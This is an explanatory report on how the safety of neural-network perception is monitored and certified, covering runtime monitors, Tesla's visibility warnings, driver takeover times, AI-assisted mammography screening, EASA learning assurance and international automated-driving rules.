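A guard that brakes for obstacles doesn't help when the car misreads a sign, because there is no obstacle to detect. The perception system would have to flag its doubtful answers so that the car could slow down or a person could step in. A flag can come from the network's confidence score, a comparison of the input with the training data, or a separate program that checks the evidence for an answer.

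### Confidence scores

A classifier computes a raw score for each label and usually turns the scores into percentages with the softmax formula, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the raw score for label i. If the raw scores for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield" are 6, 2 and 1, "stop" gets 97.6%. The simplest monitor flags any answer whose percentage is below a threshold.

The classifier's percentages add up to 100 even if the picture shows something that isn't on its list of labels, such as a dog. The formula only compares the labels on the list, so a label can get a high percentage because the others fit even worse. In one of Eykholt's images, the speed limit label scored 0.37 and the stop sign label 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the image. But an attacker can keep searching until the wrong label scores highly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying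 Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that networks often give high scores to their ordinary mistakes too.

Developers can also train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This catches mistakes that only some of the networks make. Jha and colleagues object that there is no reason to assume the networks fail independently. The poster that kept YOLO from detecting a stop sign usually did the same to Faster R-CNN, at least indoors, so comparing those two detectors would often have shown no disagreement.

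### Inputs unlike the training data

Another monitor compares each new image with the training images. One version records the lowest and highest output of each neuron during training and flags any image that produces an output outside that range. A second version measures how far the image's features are from their training averages, relative to their usual spread. If a feature averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this measure to many features and accounts for correlations between them.

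However, a network may read an unfamiliar scene correctly and misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues, who study software that finds the runway during a landing, distinguish monitors that detect unfamiliar input from monitors that detect the network's errors. They cite work by Guerin and others, who found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. For example, if the training images contained many unlabelled red cars, the monitor would treat a red car as familiar even though the detector kept missing it.

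Attackers can also design inputs that evade the monitor. Carlini and Wagner (2017) did this to all ten detectors they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) found only limited work on verifying these monitors in safety-critical fields, and warned that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose. A monitor that easily flags pictures of animals may still miss thin fog. Dario and colleagues add that researchers built most monitors for classifiers and very few for object detectors, which a car needs.

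Jha and colleagues endorse using conventional software to check whether the car is inside its operational design domain, for example on a motorway in daylight. A map and a clock are enough to check those two conditions, but they can't detect a patch of fog.

### Checking the evidence for an answer

In certified control, which Jackson and others proposed in 2021, the network has to supply a certificate with each answer, and a small conventional program checks it. This helps because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, conventional software struggles to find a small sign in a railway yard, but once a network has drawn a box around the sign, a short program can measure the shapes inside.

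Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, built such a checker for three signs used in shunting yards. Each sign shows two semicircles, and only their angle differs. One angle means stop and the other two let the train proceed. The process works like this:

1. A YOLOv8 network finds a sign and passes on the image, the box and the label.
2. The checker cuts out the box, converts it to grey and traces the outlines of the shapes.
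3. It looks for two separate shapes of plausible size whose areas and angles differ by no more than 20%.
4. It accepts the label if the shapes lie within 18 degrees of the expected angle, which is 0 for stop and 45 or 90 for the other signs.

The permitted angles do not overlap, so the same pair of shapes can't pass both as "stop" and as "proceed".

Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of the network on 45,472 images, which they made by pasting altered pictures of signs onto footage shot from trains. Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the system reports correctly.

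| Network | Precision | Recall as published | Recall over all 74,935 signs | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.54 → 0.44 | 19% |
| Small | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 19% |
| Medium | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 9% |

The checker greatly improved precision, letting through only two of the 30,619 wrong labels from the three networks. Recall falls by 5 to 12 points when every sign is counted. The published figures show a drop of only 2 to 5 points because they leave out the signs that the network mislabelled and the correct detections that the checker rejected. The pasted signs were often deliberately made dark, blurred or noisy, so neither figure predicts how the system would perform in a real yard.

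Whether a rejection is safe depends on what the train does next. If it ignores rejected signs, it may run past a real stop sign, whereas treating every rejected sign as a stop sign is safe but loses time. The checker cannot catch signs that the network misses. For those, Roßbach and Leuschel suggest a track plan that records where signs must be, so that the train can brake if the network detects none.

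Neither the checker nor the image-processing library it relies on has been formally verified yet. A proof would show that the checker applies its rules about shapes correctly, but not that only a stop sign satisfies them. One of the wrong labels the checker accepted satisfied every rule.

The same idea would probably catch the stickered stop sign, because a checker for American speed limit signs would look for a rectangle and find an octagon. But the checker would accept a well-made fake speed limit sign, and the approach would not work for pedestrians, because nobody can write down the shapes that make up a person.

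### What a car can do with a warning

Slowing down is the mildest response. If fog cuts the view to 30 metres, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop within that distance if it is travelling at no more than about 66 km/h.

If the doubt persists, the car can make a minimal-risk stop, halting where it is least likely to cause harm, such as on the hard shoulder. Stopping in a motorway lane in fog is dangerous. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop, but it can break off the landing and climb.

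A driverless car can also call a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. A person would see at once that a bicycle on the side of a van is painted. But the assistant sees only what the cameras send, so glare that hides a lorry from the network may hide it from the assistant too. The connection and the assistant's decision also take time, which hardly matters when the car is waiting at confusing roadworks but does matter at motorway speed.

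Cars with driver assistance rely on the driver, who can see the road directly but has to know when to take over.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras could not see properly. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether that software works.

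NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, listing nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data hid further crashes.

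Nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog and low sun, so the nine crashes do not give a crash rate that could be compared with that of people, who also crash in those conditions. The crashes are better evidence about the warning system, because no driver can use a warning that comes immediately before impact.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also asked why Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and whether efforts to reduce false alarms had made the software miss more real hazards. NHTSA also asked about Tesla's public statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who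 believes that statement has little reason to watch more closely in a snowstorm.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related (NHTSA, 2026). By early December 2026 the agency had neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

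### How quickly can a driver take over?

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. At 30 metres per second a car covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds, and it needs another 56 metres to stop even with hard braking.

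Some drivers take much longer than average to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. Researchers also usually measure takeover time only until the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel. The driver may not yet have understood the scene by then, and is supposed to supply the understanding that the network lacks.

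Drivers also pay less attention as they get used to a system that rarely fails. If a driver has to intervene once in 100 hours, someone who drives an hour a day will go more than three months, on average, between interventions. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he was asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators have not confirmed that it was on.

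Experts can also rely too much on a machine when they are looking directly at the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

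### A trial that measured people and software together

According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep doing this. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI software could reduce the work. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

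The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

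| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's protocol allowed the AI group's interval cancer rate to be up to 20% higher before AI counted as worse. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed narrowly. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" on Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The clearer benefits were 29% more cancers found at screening and 44% less reading for radiologists.

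The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may have saved some women from a dangerous cancer later, while others may have had treatment they never needed.

These results did not require any proof about the network. The 82 cancers include any that radiologists missed because the network's marks misled them. The trial could measure the outcome directly because interval cancers are common enough to count. Fatal crashes are much rarer, and American drivers would have to cover about 8 billion miles to have 93 of them.

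The result comes from one version of the software in one screening programme. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to one radiologist instead of two. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites, the live data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the software's thresholds.

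### When a human backup deserves credit

Suppose a car's perception makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours. A monitor flags 90% of these errors, and the driver responds in time to 95% of the flags. If the driver acts only on flags, there is an accident about every 6,900 hours. A driver who responded in time to every flag would raise that only to 10,000 hours, because the monitor still misses one error in ten. A developer who claims a longer interval has to show that drivers notice errors without a warning, even after months without a problem.

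The driver needs enough time to take over, and designers should allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. If the software takes one second to recognise a problem and the driver takes ten to respond, a car at 30 metres per second needs 386 metres to stop, including braking. No camera will show a stationary lorry from that far away in fog. The warning therefore has to come when visibility starts to drop, and the car has to slow down while the driver gets ready.

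The driver also needs information that does not come from the car's faulty perception. A dashboard display based on the car's world model will not show a pedestrian who is missing from that model, so only a driver who looks at the road can correct the error. Radiologists have the original mammogram, and their judgement is more independent if they form an opinion before they see the software's.

Finally, false alarms have to be rare or easy to handle. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a monitor detects 95% of those minutes but raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones. The driver gets an alarm about every 90 minutes, and only one in 11 or 12 is real. MASAI's software was no more selective. The 44% reduction in work implies that about 12% of mammograms went to two radiologists, and at most about one in 19 of those led to a cancer diagnosis at screening.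 But a false flag there required only one extra reading by someone whose job was to read mammograms. A driver who has to stop what they are doing for every false alarm will probably learn to ignore them. A quieter alert would be less annoying, but would make real alarms easier to miss.

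## What do checks on the development process add?

A monitor or an alert driver can catch a misreading only after the network has made it, but certifiers want to know beforehand how often misreadings are likely to happen. They cannot learn this from the network's weights, so they also inspect how its developers built and tested it.

Certifiers need the project's records even to interpret a test score. Suppose a sign reader must read 95% of signs correctly, and its developers test it on 150 images with one sign each. A network with a true accuracy of 93% has about a 17% chance of scoring at least 95% on this test. If the developers train 20 such networks, and the networks' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. The developers can then submit that network with a test report that looks like the report of an honest first attempt. The certifier can tell the difference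 only from a record of the other 19 networks.

### A sign reader for airports

EASA calls its checks on a learned component "learning assurance". In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, this is the planned work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the component performs as required, and that it copes well enough with new inputs and disturbances. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W, which adds steps for managing the data, training the network and verifying the result before installation.

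*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, applies a process of this kind to a hypothetical system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. A YOLOv2 network finds the signs in a camera image and classifies them as red mandatory signs or yellow information signs. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words.

The design assurance level depends on how the aircraft uses the system's output. Level D is enough if the system only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them. A version that can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign needs level C, and one that guides an aircraft without a pilot needs level B or A.

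### From operating conditions to images

Developers start by defining the conditions in which the network has to work. The sign reader has to work in normal light and clear visibility, at distances of up to 75 metres and angles of up to 20 degrees. The team chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the makers of a real product would have to derive them from factors such as taxiing speed and braking distance. EASA gives them little help with this, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which proposes its own method.

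The next step is to turn the conditions into requirements for the data. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, listed three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged each image with the requirements it met, and a program counted the tags. Of 552 images, 228 showed fair weather, 108 rain, 96 fog and 48 snow.

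An inspector can find problems in these lists without running the network. The weather counts add up to 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather tag. More seriously, the required distances run from 10 to 16 metres, although the team kept the earlier requirement to read signs up to 75 metres away. A network could score 100% on such images and still fail to read a sign 50 metres away.

Developers also have to show that the data are complete. Every tag in the published count has images, but the requirements allow 1,296 combinations of conditions, and at least 744 of those combinations have no image.

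The data must also be representative, meaning that they reflect how often each condition occurs in service. This can conflict with testing rare conditions thoroughly. Testers need many snow images to find out whether the network works in snow, but if snow is rare at the airports in question, those images distort the average score. Developers can report a score for each condition, then average the scores weighted by how common each condition is.

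Training data is easier to make complete when the system has few things to recognise. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose training images include every runway it will encounter in service. Developers could similarly include every sign at a chosen group of airports, though they would have to update the images whenever an airport put up a new sign.

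### Training and independent tests

The original team had 500 images from a flight simulator. They shuffled them and used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for the final test. But the images showed each sign from several positions, so a random split can put nearly identical views of one sign into both the training set and the test set. Reserving all the images from one airport for the final test would have made it harder and more informative.

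After training, the network scored above 99% on the tuning images but lower on the test images. The team examined the failures and found that some conditions had too few training images and that some boxes marking the signs were misplaced. They corrected these problems and retested, repeating the process several times until the network passed.

This was good engineering and direct evidence that a careful review of the data can improve a network. But unless the team used new test images each time, earlier test results had influenced the network's development, so the final score of over 99% was not an independent measure of its performance. A strict process would have set aside some images that nobody looked at until the end.

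The team also took about 50 real images from videos filmed in cockpits. If each image showed one sign and the network read every sign correctly, that would establish with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 6%, which is not quite enough to meet a 95% accuracy requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept, not carry out a full test.

The "precision" in their requirement is the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of real signs, which most researchers call recall. False detections do not lower this score, so the team needed separate tests to find them.

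### Bounds on unseen data

EASA also wants developers to put a number on how much worse the network might do on images it has never encountered. The simplest way is to use fresh test images. If the network gets a share e of n images wrong, its true error rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, no higher than

e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 150 images and 95% confidence, the second term is 10 percentage points. (If there are no errors at all, an exact calculation gives a better limit of 2%.)

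Developers would prefer a bound based on the training images, so that they needed fewer test images. But training selects one network from a vast number of possible ones, some of which would fit the training images by luck. The simplest bound allows for this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ), where N is the number of possible networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible versions. With 275 training images, the second term comes to about 200, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 5 percentage points would take about 4.4 billion images. Mathematicians have tighter bounds, but for large networks a fresh test set is usually more informative.

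EASA oversaw a research project on this problem, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*. EASA (2026) says the project produced practical methods and tools for assessing generalisation, data and robustness. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants will typically have to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, which suggests that theory alone does not yet provide a usable bound.

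Both formulas also assume that the images in service come from the same source as the ones the developers used. Simulator images don't meet this condition for a real airport, however many there are.

### Robustness and the installed copy

The robustness tests for the sign reader used dim light, poor visibility, and objects that carried text but were not signs. In dim light or poor visibility, the network passed if it read the sign correctly or reported nothing. This criterion is reasonable for a system that only assists a pilot, but a network that never reported anything would fail only the tests in normal conditions.

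The last step is to show that the network on the aircraft behaves like the one the developers tested. Developers train networks on powerful computers and often have to convert them to run on the smaller computers on board, for example by rounding the weights. If rounding shifts a sign's score from 0.51 to 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, the aircraft no longer reports the sign. EASA expects developers to document each conversion and show that it has not made the network worse. They can run the same images through both versions and compare the answers. The runway sign team left this step out because conventional methods can handle it.

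### Two networks for level C

For the version that can brake the aircraft, the 2023 team added a second network. The two networks, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, differ in design and programming language, were developed by different people, and were trained on images from different flight simulators. A monitor accepts an answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place.

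The monitor compares the positions of the two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass if they overlap by about half. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not base it on how often the monitor would let a wrong answer through.

Level C adds 23 objectives that the team considered relevant to machine learning. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network on an ordinary computer instead of testing the final code. For the other five, they relied on having two networks, in effect replacing evidence about each network with the assumption that the two rarely make the same mistake. Those five include tracing the network's details to requirements and measuring how thoroughly the tests cover it, which are the checks that do not work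 for learned networks.

They did not measure how often that happens, only how closely the boxes matched, and both sets of training images came from simulators. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs only level D. EASA's initial position, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, allows no reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system, so an applicant would probably need better evidence that the two networks fail separately.

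### The European rules

Learning assurance is not yet binding. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, sets out objectives that applicants can use in the meantime. On 10 November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. That proposal is meant to connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still working towards such requirements in September 2026.

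EASA (2026) published the proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that reason from written knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where a person may supervise from a distance or not be involved at all.

The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to provide detailed methods. A draft went out for consultation in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE has since moved the target to the end of December and plans to publish supporting information and example uses in mid-2027.

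EASA said at the outset that it would accept learned components only at levels C and D, and only if they had learned from labelled examples before entering service. The limit on criticality seems to remain. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the 2025 proposal initially restricts how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. The first edition of ED-324 also covers only C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Work on advanced automation does not lift the restriction, because EASA grades how much authority a system has separately from how much harm its failure could cause. The sign reader could therefore assist a pilot and perhaps brake the aircraft, but it could not guide a pilotless one.

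### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed with the company on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document for questions that the rules do not settle. The FAA thereby approved a way of showing compliance, but not a product. The network received no concessions for being a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard the case as proof that existing procedures can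 work for learned components.

The case is much easier than reading signs. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as they like. No known algorithm gives the right answer for every photograph of a sign.

EASA expected to grant its first formal approvals of learned components by the end of 2025. Its September 2026 account of recent work lists guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved product. EASA may still have granted an approval, because manufacturers and regulators often keep the details of certification projects confidential.

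The FAA has also objected that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence, and sensitivity to changes in the input, and then show that the installed system meets them. For a sign reader, a sensitivity requirement could limit how much a sticker may change the answer, and even a perfect record of how developers collected the images would not show that the system meets that limit.

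### Standards for road vehicles

The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, as when a working camera and network misread a dirty sign. Developers have to reduce the dangerous conditions they know can trigger such misreadings and search for others. ISO 21448 covers random graffiti, while deliberate attacks generally fall under a separate cybersecurity standard.

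ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, is closest to learning assurance. According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), it requires developers to document the operating conditions, the quality and origin of the training data, and how they checked that the network generalises. They must also show that the system performs safely in a representative range of real conditions and that it enforces the limits of those conditions while running.

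UL 4600 requires a complete safety case for an autonomous vehicle and lists topics the case must address, but lets developers choose their methods. The AMLAS guidance from the University of York covers only the learned component. It has six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to deploying it, and each stage produces evidence and the argument that the evidence supports. A sign reader's developers could use AMLAS to write the part of a UL 4600 safety case that deals with the network.

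### Does a good process make a safe product?

The best evidence for process checks is the safety record of airliners, whose makers have followed strict development standards for decades. But airliners also have duplicate systems, trained pilots and careful maintenance, so the record does not show how much the software process contributed. DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, does not assign a failure rate to each of its software levels, so a developer who meets every level C objective cannot claim a particular failure rate for having done so.

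Learned components do not even have a comparable record, because so few are in service. To fill part of this gap, several teams could build the same sign reader, half of them following learning assurance and half working as they normally would, and an independent tester could compare their error rates on images the teams had not seen. The runway sign project provides weaker evidence than such an experiment would, because it had only one team and no comparison group. It shows that reviewing failures can uncover bad labels and missing data, but not how much safer a programme of such reviews would make an aircraft.

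A good development process also cannot supply the high prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs. This must be confidence that the system has no faults, which is ruled out for the sign reader because its own requirement allows it to miss one sign in 20.

A developer who wants a failure rate therefore still has to measure it. The runway detector's target is at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this target takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure, which is feasible with recorded flights. The developer also needs the process records to show that those approaches were representative and that nobody tuned the network on them.

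### A flawless process and a stickered sign

Eykholt's second classifier correctly identified 95.7% of its test images, so it would have met a 95% requirement. Even if its developers had also defined the operating conditions, balanced the images, kept the test set secret and installed an exact copy of the network, the stickers would probably have worked just as well. None of those steps requires images of signs altered to fool the network, and an exact copy has the same weakness as the original.

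Developers could include stickers in the operating conditions and collect images of vandalised signs. This would help with ordinary graffiti, but representative data show what usually happens to signs, and an attacker looks for an unusual pattern. To deal with such patterns, developers would have to attack their own network during verification and count each successful attack as a failed test.

The second network in the level C design may offer less protection than it seems to, because the team paired YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN, the same two types of detector that Eykholt's group fooled with a single poster. The airport networks had different training data, so they may not share that weakness, but if they do, the monitor could not detect the shared weakness.

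EASA's concept paper deals with information security separately from learning assurance. For an airport sign, some of the protection can come from outside the neural network, because an attacker would have to get past the airport's fence and keep staff from noticing the stickers. Carmakers cannot count on this protection, because anyone can walk up to a stop sign.

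## What do regulators now accept as evidence?

Driverless cars already carry paying passengers, but engineers cannot yet guarantee that a neural network reads signs correctly, and no major regulator requires them to. Regulators instead assess the whole vehicle, its maker and its record on the road. They differ mainly in how much the maker must show before the first drive.

### The United Nations rules

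On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. It passed the same requirements under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The 1958 agreement has 62 members, including Japan and Britain, and once one member has approved a vehicle, its maker can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement should start adopting some or all of the rules, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

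Members of the 1958 agreement can still block the regulation after the June vote. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified them that regulation number 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That would take 13 objections, and the June vote was unanimous, so the rules will very probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules cover any vehicle that does all the driving in at least some conditions, including a car that lets the driver look away on a motorway but hands back control elsewhere. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes what the maker has to provide:

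- A safety case arguing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- A safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and handling risks over the product's whole life, which auditors inspect.
- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The simulators must themselves meet credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports.
- Monitoring of the vehicles in service, with reports to the authorities about significant safety events.

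A conventional brake regulation sets a test and a stopping distance. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the new rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. The representative co-chairs the working group behind the rules.

The rules do not specify how to measure a competent and careful driver. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies this concept, and no method counts as better than another. The forum expects to vote on the guidance in March, after the rules take effect.

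### The European Union

The EU's own rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, run on a fixed route or park themselves. Once an authority in one member state approves a vehicle type, the maker can register up to 1,500 vehicles of that type a year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that cap, starting with self-parking cars, which may go no faster than 30 km/h.

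The maker must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The maker must show this for the vehicle overall and for each scenario that matters to safety.

A footnote suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would need about four and a half years, but the maker needs approval before it can register the fleet. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come to only about 11 million hours at 25 mph. The limit can guide a maker's analysis, but nobody has yet driven far enough to show that a system meets it. The footnote also allows other measures.

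The authority must run or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and chooses settings such as speeds and positions. Depending on where the vehicle will drive, the tests include speed limit signs, roadworks marked with cones, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The vehicle must also not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The list of sign tests does not name stop signs, but other tests cover junctions with different rights of way.

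The rules for self-parking cars come closest to testing perception directly. The maker states the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. Testers then place an object of that size in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and check that the car stops. The test suits a car park, where the car can usually treat anything in its way as a reason to stop, but it would not show whether the car can tell one sign from another.

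### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle first needs type approval, for which officials will use the UN rules. The Transport Secretary then decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles for that decision. For example, the vehicle should obey signs and traffic law, predict hazards, stay within its design limits and avoid putting any group of road users at disproportionately greater risk. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full regime in the second half of 2027.

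The government considered a numerical target but decided against it. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, and a fair benchmark is hard to find because risk varies between roads and some police forces' collision data are unreliable. Officials also can't count a vehicle's collisions until they have authorised it.

The principles therefore describe behaviour. The government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. That inference works fairly well for people, because an examiner who watches a learner obey a few stop signs can assume the learner would also recognise one with a sticker on it. A neural network might not, so the same driving test provides much weaker evidence of its safety.

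### The United States and China

The United States has no federal approval step. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road. It collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Some states, including California, also require permits.

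Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a voluntary programme for driverless vehicles that NHTSA proposed in December 2024. Applicants would have had to supply independent assessments of their safety processes. The agency now plans tests of "behavioural competencies", which are specific things a vehicle must be able to do. In October 2026 it gave the UN working group a paper that lists these competencies, work zones and safety cases as possible chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Under self-certification, makers would presumably run such tests themselves, and the agency would check some vehicles later.

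China issued its own rules in August 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in January China's representative had told the UN working party that the national regulation was based on the draft global rules and added more detailed provisions. Manufacturers there will probably need the same kinds of evidence as elsewhere, with less freedom in how they produce it.

### Working around perception

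| | Before the vehicle may drive | Standard | Once it is on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Authority reviews the safety case, audits the maker and can require tests | Competent and careful human driver | Maker monitors the fleet and reports safety events |
| EU | Authority spot-checks the evidence, audits the maker and runs or witnesses tests | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Maker reports serious events at once and the fleet's record yearly |
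| Britain (planned) | Type approval, then authorisation by the Transport Secretary | Careful and competent human driver | Regulator monitors, government publishes a yearly report |
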